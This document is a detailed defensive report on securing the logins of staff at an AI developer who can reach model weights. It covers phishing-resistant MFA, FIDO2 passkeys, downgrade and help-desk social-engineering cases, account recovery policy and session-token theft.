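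Most attacks on passwords are automated. Criminals use software to try usernames and passwords stolen from one site on thousands of others, because people reuse passwords. Each attempt costs almost nothing. Any of the second factors above stops most of these attempts, because the password alone is no longer enough to log in. CISA said in guidance quoted by SC Media that "any form of MFA is better than no MFA". To get past a second factor, the attacker has to choose a particular person and trick them while the login is in progress.

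The choice of factor still matters. The comparison below builds on CISA's ranking, as SecurityWeek reported it.

| Second factor | Bulk attempts with stolen passwords | SIM swapping | Repeated prompts | Relay phishing or a guided call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | Stops most | Vulnerable | Does not apply | Vulnerable |
| App code | Stops most | Resists | Does not apply | Vulnerable |
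| Push approval | Stops most | Resists | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Push with number matching | Stops most | Resists | Resists | Vulnerable |

App codes and number matching are clearly better than text-message codes and plain push approvals. Turning on number matching often takes only a settings change, so there is little reason to delay. A company should also remove the weaker methods it no longer needs, because an attacker who has the password can often choose any method the login page still offers.

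Mandiant goes further and recommends removing text messages, phone calls, push notifications and email as login methods. Its list leaves out app codes, but a caller can ask for an app code just as easily, so a company that switched to them from push would remain exposed to the January attacks. Mandiant and Okta both recommend phishing-resistant methods instead. Okta sells one, but NIST and CISA, which have no product to sell, also favour them.

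These attacks show how little protection SL1 gives, because text and app codes are enough to meet it. With rented kits and hired callers, one reasonably capable person can probably now run a guided call, which puts the attack within reach of the attackers SL2 is meant to stop. When RAND published its levels in 2024, such a call might have seemed to require an organised group.

If security keys are scarce at first, they should go to the people who can access the weights and those who administer the identity provider. Everyone else, including contractors, should get them soon afterwards, because Uber's intruder started with a contractor's account and then used employees' accounts to gain wider permissions.

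## Security keys and passkeys: how a login is tied to the real site

A relay defeats text codes and push approvals because neither depends on which site the user is visiting. FIDO2 prevents this by including the site's address in the login proof. It consists of two open standards: WebAuthn, which covers the exchange between a website and a browser, and CTAP, which covers the exchange between the browser and a separate device such as a security key. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains WebAuthn, and *Web Authentication* (2026) is its third version.

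In W3C's terminology, an authenticator is whatever holds the user's private keys. It can be a USB security key, a chip inside a laptop or phone, or a password manager. A passkey is a FIDO2 private key together with a few details, such as the site and account it belongs to.

### Registering a key

A user has to register an authenticator with a site before logging in with it:

1. The user logs in some other way and asks to add a key. The server sends the browser a challenge, which is a random value made for this one occasion (32 bytes long in W3C's sample code). It also sends the site's domain name, the user's account ID and a list of the signature methods it accepts.
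2. The browser checks that the page is entitled to use that domain name, then passes the request to the authenticator.
3. The user touches the authenticator and usually enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint.
4. The authenticator creates a new key pair for this site and account. It keeps the private key and returns the public key, sometimes with an attestation, which is a signed statement about what kind of device it is.
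5. The server checks the reply and stores the public key with the user's account.

Someone who steals the server's database gets only public keys, whereas a thief who stole the secrets behind authentication apps could calculate everyone's codes.

The registration of a security key or passkey is only as trustworthy as the login before it. Okta has observed telephone callers targeting registration since April 2026.

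### Logging in

At each later login, the server sends a new challenge. The browser then writes a record called the client data. It contains the type of request (login or registration), the challenge, and the origin, which is the address of the page making the request, such as https://login.example.com. The browser fills in the origin itself, so a malicious page cannot supply a false one.

The browser calculates a SHA-256 hash of this record, a 32-byte fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It sends the hash to the authenticator along with the site's domain name. The authenticator finds the key it created for that name, waits for the user's touch or PIN, and assembles 37 bytes of its own, called the authenticator data: a 32-byte hash of the domain name, one byte of yes-or-no flags and a four-byte counter. Finally it signs both parts:

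signature = Sign(private key, authenticatorData ‖ SHA-256(clientDataJSON))

The ‖ sign means joining two pieces of data end to end, and clientDataJSON is the client data written out as text. In a simple login, the authenticator therefore signs 37 + 32 = 69 bytes. The server receives the client data, the authenticator data and the signature, and makes these checks:

| Check | What the server requires | What it prevents |
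|---|---|---|
| Type | The record is for a login | Reuse of a signature made during registration |
| Challenge | It matches the one just issued | Reuse of a signature from an earlier login |
| Origin | The address is one the server expects | A login that began on another site |
| Site hash | It matches the site's domain name | Use of a key made for another site |
| User-presence flag | The authenticator recorded a touch or similar action | Software using the key without the user |
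| User-verification flag, if the site requires it | The authenticator checked a PIN, fingerprint or face | Use of a lost or borrowed key |
| Signature | It matches the stored public key | Any change to the signed data, or a login without the private key |

The counter normally rises with each use. If it does not, someone may have copied the key, although W3C warns that a faulty device or out-of-order replies can also cause this.

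With user verification switched on, the user supplies two factors in one action, the device and the PIN or fingerprint that unlocks it. The PIN goes only to the authenticator, so a fake site that tricked someone into typing it could not use it without the device.

### What happens on a look-alike site

Suppose a company's staff log in at login.example.com, and their keys are registered to example.com. An attacker sets up a relay at login-example.com. A researcher follows a link there and types a password, and the attacker's server sends it to the real site. The real site accepts the password and issues a challenge, which the attacker's server passes to the fake page in the researcher's browser. The attacker now needs the researcher's key to sign the challenge.

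In an ordinary phishing attack, the fake page requests a signature from the key for example.com. The browser compares that name with the page's own address. Because login-example.com is neither example.com nor a subdomain of it, the browser rejects the request without passing it to the security key.

The page could instead ask for a key belonging to login-example.com, which the browser would allow. But the researcher has no such key, and if the attacker persuaded them to create one, the real server would not have its public half.

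The server's checks would still protect the researcher if a faulty browser let the original request through. The browser would record https://login-example.com as the origin, and the server would reject it. If the attacker changed the origin to the real site's before forwarding the record, the hash would change and the signature would no longer match.

The researcher does not have to notice the hyphen in the address. A caller posing as IT support cannot trick them into reading out a login code, because there is no code. The attacker still has the password, so the company needs to reset it.

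The server's origin check matters more when the attacker controls a page on the company's own domain. A browser lets any page under example.com request the key for example.com. If an intruder took over a forgotten test site at old-demo.example.com, a request from there would pass the browser's check and produce the correct site hash, so the server could reject it only by checking the origin. A company should list its exact login addresses on the server and not accept every address that ends in its domain. W3C's standard also lets a site publish a list of related domains that may use its keys, such as its sites for other countries, and the company then has to secure those too.

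### Where the private key is kept

FIDO2 works the same way for every authenticator, but authenticators differ in how well they protect the private key. The comparison includes smart cards, which use an older system.

| Method | Where the private key is | Can it be copied? | What attestation can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | A chip in the key | Not by design | The make and model of the key |
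| Device-bound passkey | Usually a security chip in one laptop or phone | Not by design | The type of chip or app, if the device supports attestation |
| Synced passkey | Every device signed in to the user's account with a provider such as Apple or Google | Yes, since syncing makes copies | Usually nothing about where the copies are |
| Smart card | A chip in the card | Not by design | Nothing through FIDO2; a certificate from the employer names the cardholder |

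A hardware key can produce an attestation because its manufacturer installs a second private key in it. During registration, the device signs the new public key with this attestation key. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and learns which model created the passkey. Devices of the same model often share an attestation key, so the signature normally identifies the model and not the individual device. W3C also defines a form of attestation that includes a serial number, for companies that issue their own keys.

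Without this signature, the server has little evidence of what kind of authenticator created the passkey. Authenticators report a model number, but any software could send the number of a well-known security key. Some authenticators sign the statement with the new passkey itself, which proves nothing about the hardware.

The authenticator data also has a flag for whether the passkey can be backed up and another for whether a backup exists. A server can use the first flag to reject synced passkeys. Again, it needs attestation to verify that the flag is accurate.

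A smart card signs a record of the encrypted connection between the user's computer and the server. A fake site has its own connection to the victim, so a signature made there would not work on the real site. *Threat actors* (Winterford, 2025) lists PIV cards, the US government's smart cards, among the phishing-resistant methods Okta supports. The cards need readers and a system for issuing certificates, so security keys would probably be easier for a young AI company.

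### Synced passkeys for staff who can reach the weights

Synced passkeys resist phishing as well as hardware keys do, because the browser and server make the same checks. They cost nothing extra, and a researcher who loses a phone can get the passkey back on a new one. This also helps security, because fewer employees get locked out and have to call a help desk that an impostor might also be calling.

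The objection, as the security company ThreatLocker points out, is that a copy of the private key sits in an employee's personal cloud account, and the employer can't control how that account is recovered. An attacker who took over the account might obtain the passkey without going through the employer.

Attackers can also use malware. In *Pass the Passkey*, a study of Google's synced passkeys for Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, Olshtein (2026) showed that malware on a user's computer could misuse the processes for adding devices and recovering accounts, and extract the private keys of all the user's synced passkeys.

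Malware that can copy a passkey's private key could also wait for the researcher to log in and then steal the session token, whichever kind of key the researcher uses. But a copied private key is worse than a stolen session, because the thief can use it from another computer to answer every request for a fresh login until somebody removes the passkey from the account. That would defeat the re-authentication rule at SL2. With a hardware key, the thief would need the researcher to touch the key again for each fresh login.

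W3C's examples pair synced passkeys with consumers and device-bound ones with employees, though only as illustrations. The same split makes sense among an AI developer's staff. Synced passkeys are good enough for most staff and far better than codes. People who can open the weights or administer the identity provider should have hardware keys or other device-bound passkeys. Each also needs a spare, registered in advance, so that a lost key does not force the company to use a weaker recovery method.

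Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID, lets administrators allow device-bound passkeys, synced passkeys or both for different groups, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Entra ID to auto-enable passkey profiles and synced passkeys*. Turning on attestation enforcement excludes synced passkeys.

### Evidence from Google and Cloudflare

The best-known numbers on how often extra login checks stop hijackers come from a year-long study by Google, New York University and the University of California, San Diego. It covered 350,000 hijacking attempts on 1.2 million users, according to TechSpot's *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers*. Google asked for additional proof when a login looked suspicious, and the researchers measured how often each kind worked. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) gives the rates for codes and prompts, and HotHardware's *Google Preaches Importance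 Of Basic Account Hygiene To Combat Hackers* gives those for security keys.

| Extra proof | Automated attacks blocked | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Text codes did very well against everything except targeted attacks, where about a quarter of attempts succeeded. An attacker can also try several people. If ten independent attempts each had a 24 per cent chance of getting past a text code, at least one would succeed about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.76¹⁰). For phone prompts, the figure would be about 65 per cent.

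Some of the targeted attacks came from "hack for hire" groups that charged about $750 per account, which is within the budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker. The groups impersonated relatives, colleagues or Google itself, and some used phishing pages that checked the password immediately and then asked for the code sent by text. Criminals can now rent such tools, so text codes would probably block a smaller share of attacks today.

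The 100 per cent figure for security keys may overstate the protection they give, because Google did not assign keys to users at random, and people who choose them may be harder to fool anyway. Thomas and Moscicki report that no user who relied exclusively on security keys fell for targeted phishing, but they do not say how many such users were attacked. If 100 were attacked, seeing no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. The accounts were also ordinary Google accounts, not company logins. Still, the result is what we would expect from the design of FIDO2, which is a better reason to believe it than the percentage alone.

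An attack on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, is closer to the situation of an AI developer. On 20 July 2022, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received text messages in less than a minute (Cloudflare, 2022). The messages linked to a copy of the company's Okta login page at cloudflare-okta.com, a domain the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The page immediately forwarded each password to the attacker, then asked for a code from the employee's authenticator app.

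Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on the phishing page. The attacker tried the correct passwords on the real login page but could not get in, because Cloudflare required a FIDO2 security key for every application. The phishing page was also designed to download a remote-control program after an employee entered a login code, but no employee reached that step.

Cloudflare's monitoring for look-alike addresses missed the fake site because the address had been registered so recently. Employees reported the messages almost at once, the hosting company took the site down after 36 minutes, and Cloudflare's security team reset the stolen passwords 11 minutes later. If Cloudflare had used app codes, even this quick response would probably have come too late.

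Around the same time, a very similar attack compromised Twilio, a communications company, and data from the attacker's server indicated that the same attacker was responsible. Comparing two companies is not a controlled experiment, and Cloudflare sells some of the products it credits in its account. But the failed logins at Cloudflare are direct evidence that the security keys stopped the attacker, who had correct passwords and lacked only the key.

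Cloudflare also wrote that neither it nor Google had seen a successful phishing attack since giving security keys to their staff. The claim about Google's staff is second-hand, but it is consistent with the results for Google's users.

### Pushing users back to a weaker method

Attackers who cannot relay a passkey try to get the user to log in another way. Winterford describes phishing messages sent over Slack in the name of a company's chief executive. The messages led to a relay phishing page and asked staff not to use Okta FastPass, Okta's phishing-resistant login, which uses a key held on the user's device.

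Other attackers have asked privileged users to unplug their security keys, or built login pages that made a working key seem broken. A user who believes the key is broken may click "try another way" and enter a code sent by text message, which the attacker can relay.

These downgrade attacks, as Okta calls them, work only if the user still has a weaker method registered and the company's policy still accepts it. Giving everyone a security key changes neither condition. An administrator has to set the login policy to require a phishing-resistant method, and should then remove the weaker methods. The policy comes first because it takes effect immediately for everyone, including users whose weaker methods the administrator has overlooked.

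Identity providers have sometimes made older login methods hard to avoid. Entra users had to set up another method, such as text messages or voice calls, before they could add a passkey. Microsoft (2026) planned to start removing this requirement in November 2026. A company that adopted passkeys earlier may therefore have a text-message option on nearly every account.

Downgrade attempts are likely to become more common as passkeys spread. In October 2026, Okta reported that subverting identity controls was still hackers' top priority and described their efforts to get around strong logins (Geller, 2026, *AI underscores singular importance of phishing-resistant authentication, Okta says*). A strict policy can also help expose these efforts. Okta's researchers discovered the VoidProxy relay service after FastPass blocked a targeted user's login through it, according to the company's *Why basic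 MFA isn't enough to defeat modern phishing* (2026).

### The PoisonSeed report and its correction

In July 2025, Expel reported that a group called PoisonSeed had found a way to bypass FIDO2. The supposed attack used cross-device login, which lets someone log in on a computer with a passkey stored on a phone. The computer displays a QR code, the user scans it with the phone, and the phone signs the challenge.

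According to Expel, the attacker typed a stolen password into the real Okta page, requested cross-device login and copied the resulting barcode onto a fake page. The victim scanned it, and the attacker got in.

The next day, Goodin argued in *Phishers have found a way to downgrade—not bypass—FIDO MFA* (2025) that this could not have worked as described. The phone must be within Bluetooth range of the computer that is logging in, and the attacker was somewhere else. Goodin concluded that the attacker had probably downgraded the login to a weaker method, and an Expel representative agreed.

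That explanation was also wrong. Eight days after the original report, Expel said in *An important update (and apology) on our PoisonSeed blog* (2025) that its evidence did not support the findings. Okta's logs showed that the stolen password worked, but every later MFA challenge failed and the attacker never gained access.

Goodin also argued that the attack should fail because the phone would sign for the fake site's domain. This seems mistaken. The barcode came from the attacker's browser, which was on the genuine Okta page, so the origin would have been correct. The main protection in a relayed cross-device login is that the phone must be near the computer that is logging in. This stops a criminal in another country, but perhaps not a well-funded attacker who can put a Bluetooth device near a researcher. A developer preparing for such attackers could issue security keys that plug into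 the laptop to staff who have access to weights, and refuse passkeys held on phones.

### Sites that skip the user-verification check

Some weaknesses are in the websites. Olshtein found that certain sites don't check the user-verification flag, so they accept a signature even when the authenticator hasn't asked for a PIN, fingerprint or face. The passkey then counts as only one factor. Malware on an infected computer could use this to log in without the user doing anything.

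The mistake is easy to make because WebAuthn lets sites set user verification to "required", "preferred" or "discouraged", and the default is "preferred". With that setting, the browser asks for verification where possible, but the login succeeds without it. This is reasonable if the user has also typed a password. But if the passkey replaces the password, anyone who picks up an unlocked security key could log in by touching it.

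A site that relies on passkeys alone should set user verification to "required" and have its server confirm the user-verification flag in the signed data. The setting only instructs the browser, and an attacker's software could ignore it. A developer that buys its identity provider from a supplier can ask whether the server makes this check. It should also look for the check in any internal tools with their own passkey login, since a small team may have written that code quickly.

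### How many people use these methods

Most employees still log in with a weaker method. *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (Liu, 2025) analysed logins by the staff of Okta's business customers and measured the share of users who used each method during a month.

| Method | January 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Password | 95.1% | 93.0% |
| Text-message code | 17.5% | 15.3% |
| Okta FastPass | 6.7% | 13.3% |
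| Any phishing-resistant method | 8.6% | 14.0% |

The last row combines FastPass, WebAuthn and smart cards, counting each person once. Subtracting the FastPass users leaves only 0.7 per cent of users, who relied on WebAuthn or a smart card without also using FastPass. Almost all the growth came from FastPass, Okta's own product. Okta's earlier edition, *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2024* (2024), used a slightly different method and found that WebAuthn use rose from 2 to 3 per cent of users in a year.

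Liu also found that WebAuthn and FastPass were easier to use than passwords and codes, based on measures such as login time and failure rate. Okta designed the scoring and sells FastPass, so the ranking is weaker evidence than the usage figures.

Knowing about passkeys does not seem to be enough to make people give up passwords. In a survey by Okta and the security-key maker Yubico, 87 per cent of security professionals knew about passkeys, but 43 per cent still logged in to work with passwords (Pogorelec, 2026, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*).

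Companies adopt phishing-resistant authentication much faster once they know that someone is attacking them. Okta's *The most targeted companies choose phishing resistant MFA* (2025) followed 35 organisations targeted by the criminal group it calls Scatter Swine, better known as Scattered Spider. Before Okta first warned them, most protected only a few privileged users this way, and the median organisation had registered 23 per cent of its users for phishing-resistant methods. By March 2024 the median was 95 per cent. A leading AI developer can safely assume that it is a target and adopt these methods before it receives a warning.

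Mandates also increase adoption. Okta made MFA mandatory for its administrator console in 2024, and by August 2025 all its customers' administrators were using it, though Okta accepted any kind of MFA.

Microsoft is now applying similar pressure to ordinary users. Microsoft (2026) announced that passkeys would become the default in Entra ID from 1 September 2026, and that it would stop delivering text-message and voice codes on 1 February 2027. One reason it gave was that some AI-assisted phishing campaigns had persuaded as many as 54 per cent of recipients to click, compared with about 12 per cent for traditional campaigns.

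The change allows exceptions. Microsoft's *MC1426371* (2026), a notice to administrators updated in September, says that users can skip the first prompts to register a passkey and that companies can temporarily opt out. Even after February, a company can keep text and voice codes by paying an outside telecoms provider. Its users would then have both a passkey and a weaker method on the same account, which a downgrade attack requires.

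The notice also lets global administrators, the most powerful accounts in Entra, keep Microsoft's text and voice codes until 1 July 2027, five months longer than most users. An AI developer should remove those methods from its global administrators' accounts first, because an intruder with one of those accounts could change the login rules for everyone who can reach the weights.

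## Enrolment, recovery and the help desk

A downgrade attack relies on a weaker login method that the account already has. Attackers can also add a method of their own, often by persuading an employee or the company's help desk to approve it. For example, if a thief registers their own security key to a researcher's account, every later login with that key will pass all of FIDO2's checks.

An account is therefore only as secure as the easiest way to add or replace one of its login methods. Microsoft (2026) made a similar point about an account's weakest credential. Suppose security keys stop every attempt to phish a developer's researchers, but the help desk wrongly resets an account in one in twenty calls. An attacker who makes ten independent calls would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one reset (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

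A help-desk agent who can replace a researcher's security key can, in effect, access whatever the researcher can. A developer that limits how many people have access to its weights, as RAND asks at SL3, should include those agents in its count.

### From first issue to departure

New employees don't yet have a login method to prove who they are. If a company emails them a temporary password and lets whoever uses it first register a second factor, anyone who reads the email before the employee does can take over the account.

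Employees later add other devices, such as a spare key or a new phone, and normally approve each addition with a method they already have. If the company accepts a text-message code as approval for adding a security key, an attacker who obtains one code can add their own key. Synced passkeys reach new devices through the passkey provider's own process, which the malware Olshtein studied could misuse.

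An employee who loses one key can use another to cancel it and register a replacement. An employee who has lost every login method needs a reset, either through a "forgot password" page or from the help desk. Resets are hard to secure because they have to work for someone who has no login method, and an impostor is in the same position. Some companies still use security questions, but Microsoft will stop accepting them for password resets in Entra ID in January 2027 because attackers can guess the answers or trick users into revealing them.

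When someone leaves, the company should cancel their account and their login methods, including any key registered directly with the storage system. It should also delete old recovery phone numbers for both former and current staff, because mobile companies eventually give those numbers to new customers.

### Calls to the help desk

In the summer of 2023, callers asked IT service desks at several American companies to reset every second factor on the accounts of highly privileged users. Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) reports that the callers seemed to already have the passwords, or a way to interfere with the companies' password checks. At Okta's customers, they targeted super administrators, who can change almost any login setting.

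After a successful reset, the attackers gave other accounts more privileges and sometimes removed the second-factor requirement. They also connected their own identity provider to the victim's, much as the SolarWinds attackers had done, and used it to enter applications as other employees. One wrong reset could therefore give them access to many accounts. Okta advised companies to check callers visually and, as Waldman reported, to get a line manager's approval before resetting anything.

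The most detailed public record of such calls comes from a lawsuit over an August 2023 attack on Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products. Clorox sued Cognizant, the IT company it had hired to run its help desk, in 2025, and the complaint includes partial transcripts. In one, the caller says they have no password and the agent offers to provide one.

According to The Record, the caller did not have the password for Clorox's VPN either, and the agent agreed to reset both. The agent then reset the caller's Microsoft MFA. The caller rang twice more that day, first to ask for another Microsoft MFA reset and then for another reset of their Okta credentials. Clorox says the agents made these changes without checking who was calling.

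Clorox is seeking $380 million from Cognizant, including $49 million for direct remediation, according to CPO Magazine. Cognizant says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of services, which it "reasonably performed". *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case continue, without deciding whose account is right.

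The agents could have asked for the caller's employee number or manager's name, as Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) notes. These would have been weak checks, because attackers often research a company before they call. LevelBlue's *Why Attackers Are Bypassing Phishing Emails and Targeting Identity Instead* lists LinkedIn, company websites and data from earlier breaches among the sources attackers use.

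The casino company MGM Resorts suffered a similar attack in September 2023. Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, said it began at the IT help desk (The Star, *MGM Resorts hackers broke in after tricking IT service desk*, 2023). MGM's chief executive told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the call centre for technical staff was "the layer that got engineered".

It is less clear what the caller asked for or what the agent checked. In a popular version of the story, the attackers found an employee on LinkedIn and needed only a ten-minute call. That version came from someone whose claim to belong to the group is doubtful.

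MGM Resorts (2023) estimated that the disruption from the attack reduced its resorts' earnings by about $100 million, and it reported less than $10 million in one-time costs for consultants, lawyers and other advisers. The attackers also took customers' personal information, including some passport and Social Security numbers. MGM refused to pay a ransom, partly because it expected recovery to take just as long with the attackers' decryption keys.

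In July 2025 British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods. In *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*, Krebs (2025) reported that the attacks had been linked to Scattered Spider, a group that often impersonates employees or contractors in calls to help desks. The attackers could plausibly have got into Marks & Spencer through such a call, but the group's usual methods do not establish what a caller asked for there or what an agent checked.

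*The FBI wrote down the Scattered Spider playbook* (Cardiet, 2026) summarises American prosecutors' criminal complaint about an attack on a luxury retailer in May 2025. Callers posing as employees asked the help desk to reset the employees' passwords and the mobile devices used for MFA. Within about three hours the attackers controlled three accounts, two of which belonged to IT administrators. Over three days they copied at least 77 gigabytes of data.

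That would be enough to hold a model with about 38 billion weights at two bytes each, though the largest models are far bigger. The Justice Department alleges in *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group “Scattered Spider” Arrested in Finland* that the attackers demanded about $8 million, and that the retailer removed them from its network and paid nothing but still lost at least $2 million. In a separate case, prosecutors accused a London teenager of using help-desk calls in a scheme that extorted $115 million from 47 American organisations (Fortune, 2025).

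### Calls about passkeys and password resets

Attackers also call employees directly. A group that Okta labels O-UNC-066 poses as their employer's IT team and tells them they need to register a new passkey. The caller sends them to fake Microsoft pages that collect a password and a second factor, as in other phone-guided phishing.

More fake pages then simulate creating the passkey. They show a list of words for the employee to save as a "recovery key", an idea borrowed from cryptocurrency wallets that has no known role in Microsoft's process. Okta thinks this keeps the employee busy while the attacker registers a passkey on the real account. Microsoft then emails the employee that a passkey has been added, and the employee assumes it is the one they were setting up.

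Okta inferred much of this from the phishing kit's code. It assumed that an operator was entering the stolen details on Microsoft's site, called the passkey registration "likely", and had not directly observed any Microsoft accounts being compromised. A companion article from Okta states the registration as fact, but the evidence better supports "likely".

In September, Microsoft (2026) described real intrusions since May that began with similar calls and messages about passkeys. It found that attackers often used the passkey story to steal a login rather than to register a passkey. They then typically added their own phone number, authentication app or software code generator to the account. In one log, a code generator with no device name appeared less than three minutes after the user's own app had last authenticated. Microsoft's evidence does not confirm that the login methods attackers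 add are passkeys.

One in five of the warnings Okta sent to customers in one month of 2026 concerned phishing domains containing the word "passkey". This is a share of Okta's warnings, not of all attacks, but it suggests that passkeys are a popular cover story for phishing. The story is also believable, because Microsoft now prompts users who rely on text or voice codes to register a passkey (Pomaranski, *Can passkeys be phished?*).

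Another group, O-UNC-067, has been active since at least June 2026 and appears to need no fake website. It looks for companies with a public password-reset page and checks which proofs of identity the page accepts. If any can be phished, the attacker phones an employee and starts a reset during the call. The employee, believing the caller is from IT, then reads out a code or approves a push notification.

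Okta has not seen this group use phishing kits to take over accounts. A company could require security keys for every login and still be vulnerable if its reset page accepts text-message codes.

### A passkey that survives a password reset

A criminal toolkit called iAuthFlow V2 automates adding a login method. It sells for $10,000 before extras, which is the whole budget of an OC2 attacker in RAND's scheme. Abnormal AI's *iAuthFlow v2 Enrolls Google Passkeys That Survive Password Resets* (2026) analyses a video in which the seller uses it against a test Gmail account.

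The target types a password and an app code into a fake page, and the toolkit passes them to a browser on the attacker's server. Six seconds after that browser logs in, the toolkit has registered a passkey that the attacker controls. The target then changes the password, which ends the attacker's session, but the attacker clicks "try another way" and uses the new passkey to get back into the mailbox. The test account already had a genuine passkey, but that did not prevent this because Google also accepted the app code.

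Abnormal AI did not run the toolkit or reproduce the attack. Very little is known about the toolkit beyond the seller's own posts, according to SecurityWeek's *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets*. Still, it is plausible that an attacker could keep access after a password reset, because a passkey does not depend on the password and stays on the account until someone deletes it.

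Many companies would respond to a stolen login by resetting the password and ending the user's sessions, but a threat researcher told SC Media that most recovery plans do not account for a device the attacker has added. The security team should also keep the account locked while it deletes unfamiliar passkeys, security keys and phone numbers and checks email forwarding rules and connected applications. Otherwise, an intruder with a live session could register another passkey during the clean-up.

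### Defences, strongest first

| Defence | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Registering keys before issuing them | A new employee never has to log in with something weaker | Someone intercepts both the key and its PIN |
| A phishing-resistant check before any login method is added | A stolen code or session is not enough to add one | The employee has lost every key |
| Two keys per person | Losing one key does not require a reset | The employee keeps both in one bag |
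| Identity check in person or by video | Someone compares the employee with an official document | A forged document or, on video, a fake face |
| Manager confirmation | Someone who knows the employee confirms the request | The impostor fools the manager or controls the manager's account |
| Delays and alerts | The real employee has time to object | The employee ignores the alert or misunderstands it |

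With the top three, nobody at the help desk has to judge whether a caller is honest. Okta describes the first two together as its strongest configuration. They would block O-UNC-067's resets, because an employee can't read out a security key's signature over the phone. They would also stop the attack in the iAuthFlow video, provided the check requires a new signature each time and doesn't rely on the earlier login.

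Microsoft recommends requiring a fresh login whenever someone adds an authentication method, and limiting registration to company-managed devices or known locations. A company that has not yet given everyone keys can start with the staff who have them and allow a weaker check for new employees during their first few days. Once everyone has at least two strong methods on separate devices, it can remove the "forgot password" link.

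The other defences are for the few people who lose every authenticator, and they work better in combination. Managers should confirm these people's requests by phoning a number from the staff directory. A chat message is weaker evidence, because Microsoft has seen attackers use stolen accounts to send colleagues messages about passkeys through Teams. Alerts should go to the security team as well as the employee, because O-UNC-066's victims expect an email about a new passkey.

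Okta also advises companies not to let ordinary help-desk staff reset powerful administrators' accounts. An AI developer should apply the same rule to the accounts of everyone who can open the weights.

### Cloned voices and faces

Software can imitate a voice from a short recording, and many AI researchers have talks online, so a familiar voice is poor evidence of identity. Voice cloning probably makes little difference at a large or outsourced help desk, where the agent has never heard the employee speak. It is a bigger threat to checks in which a manager confirms the employee's identity, because these rely on the manager knowing the employee.

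Video checks have a similar weakness, since software can replace a caller's face during a live call. Commercial identity services compare a face with a government document and often add a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. An attacker may try to defeat this by sending the service generated video instead of the camera's picture. These checks still make an attack harder, but they may become less reliable as the software improves. A developer should not restore access to weights based on a remote check alone.

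### When a researcher loses both keys abroad

Suppose a researcher who can open the weights is at a conference abroad, and a thief takes the bag containing both security keys. The researcher phones the help desk and needs access by morning. LevelBlue lists being locked out while travelling among the stories attackers commonly tell, so the agent can't judge the call by how plausible it sounds. A developer could use the following policy:

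1. **Suspend access.** The agent ends the researcher's sessions, suspends both keys and removes permission to open the weights. The agent can do this for any caller, because a hoax would cost only some lost work. A researcher who still has a key can use it to reverse the suspension. Without that option, an attacker could falsely report a loss to force the researcher into the weaker recovery process.
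2. **Look for another strong method.** If the researcher still has a company laptop with its own device-bound passkey, they can use that to register a new key and skip the remaining steps.
3. **Call back.** The researcher's manager phones the number in the staff directory, after checking that nobody has changed it recently, and confirms the trip and the theft. If the thief also took the phone, the researcher has to visit a company office.
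4. **Check identity.** At an office, a member of staff compares the researcher with their passport and staff photograph. If there is no office nearby, the researcher completes an online document and face check, then joins a video call with the manager and a close colleague.
5. **Wait, then restore a little.** A member of the security team gives a second approval. The system alerts the researcher, the manager and the security team, and waits 24 hours. It then issues a code that works once, within an hour, on a company laptop. The researcher uses it to register a temporary passkey, which opens email and calendars but not the code store, the weights or the identity provider's settings.
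6. **Replace the keys in person.** When the researcher returns, the security team hands over two keys that it has already registered, deletes the old keys and the temporary passkey, and reviews what the account did in the meantime. The researcher then applies again for access to the weights.

The researcher might be unable to open the weights for a week or more. Colleagues with access can look after any running jobs, so there is little reason to use a break-glass account. Senior staff should follow the same steps, because attackers also impersonate executives. An impostor who passed every remote check would get access to the researcher's email, which could be damaging, but not to the weights.

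The developer should enforce these limits in software, so that a help-desk agent can suspend a researcher's account but cannot reset it. Clorox says that it gave Cognizant a written procedure for checking callers and that the agents did not follow it.

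## Session tokens: what can be stolen after a login

An intruder who can't get past a login or trick the help desk can wait until the real user has logged in, then copy the session token. Most logins create more than one token. A session cookie keeps the browser logged in to a website. Programs that contact a service directly, such as a command-line tool, use an access token, which lists what the program may do. Because access tokens expire quickly, the program often also gets a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without involving the user.

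| Token | What it opens | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Session cookie for one application | That application, as the logged-in user | Hours to weeks |
| Session cookie for the identity provider | Every application the user can reach through single sign-on | Hours to weeks |
| Access token | The services and actions it lists | Often about an hour |
| Refresh token | New access tokens with the same permissions | Days to months, or until someone cancels it |

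Most of these are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) shows a sample session cookie, a string of 32 letters and digits. Nobody could guess it, but anyone who copies it can use the account. The server checks only that the string is valid, so a copied cookie works whether the user logged in with a weak password or a hardware security key.

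### Infostealers and diagnostic files

An infostealer is malware that copies saved passwords and session tokens from a computer. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) explain that an infostealer can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies, or wait for the user to log in to more accounts. They say software alone cannot reliably prevent this on any operating system.

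Criminals bundle stolen logins and trade or sell them. A criminal who infects a researcher's laptop may have no interest in AI but could sell the session to someone who does.

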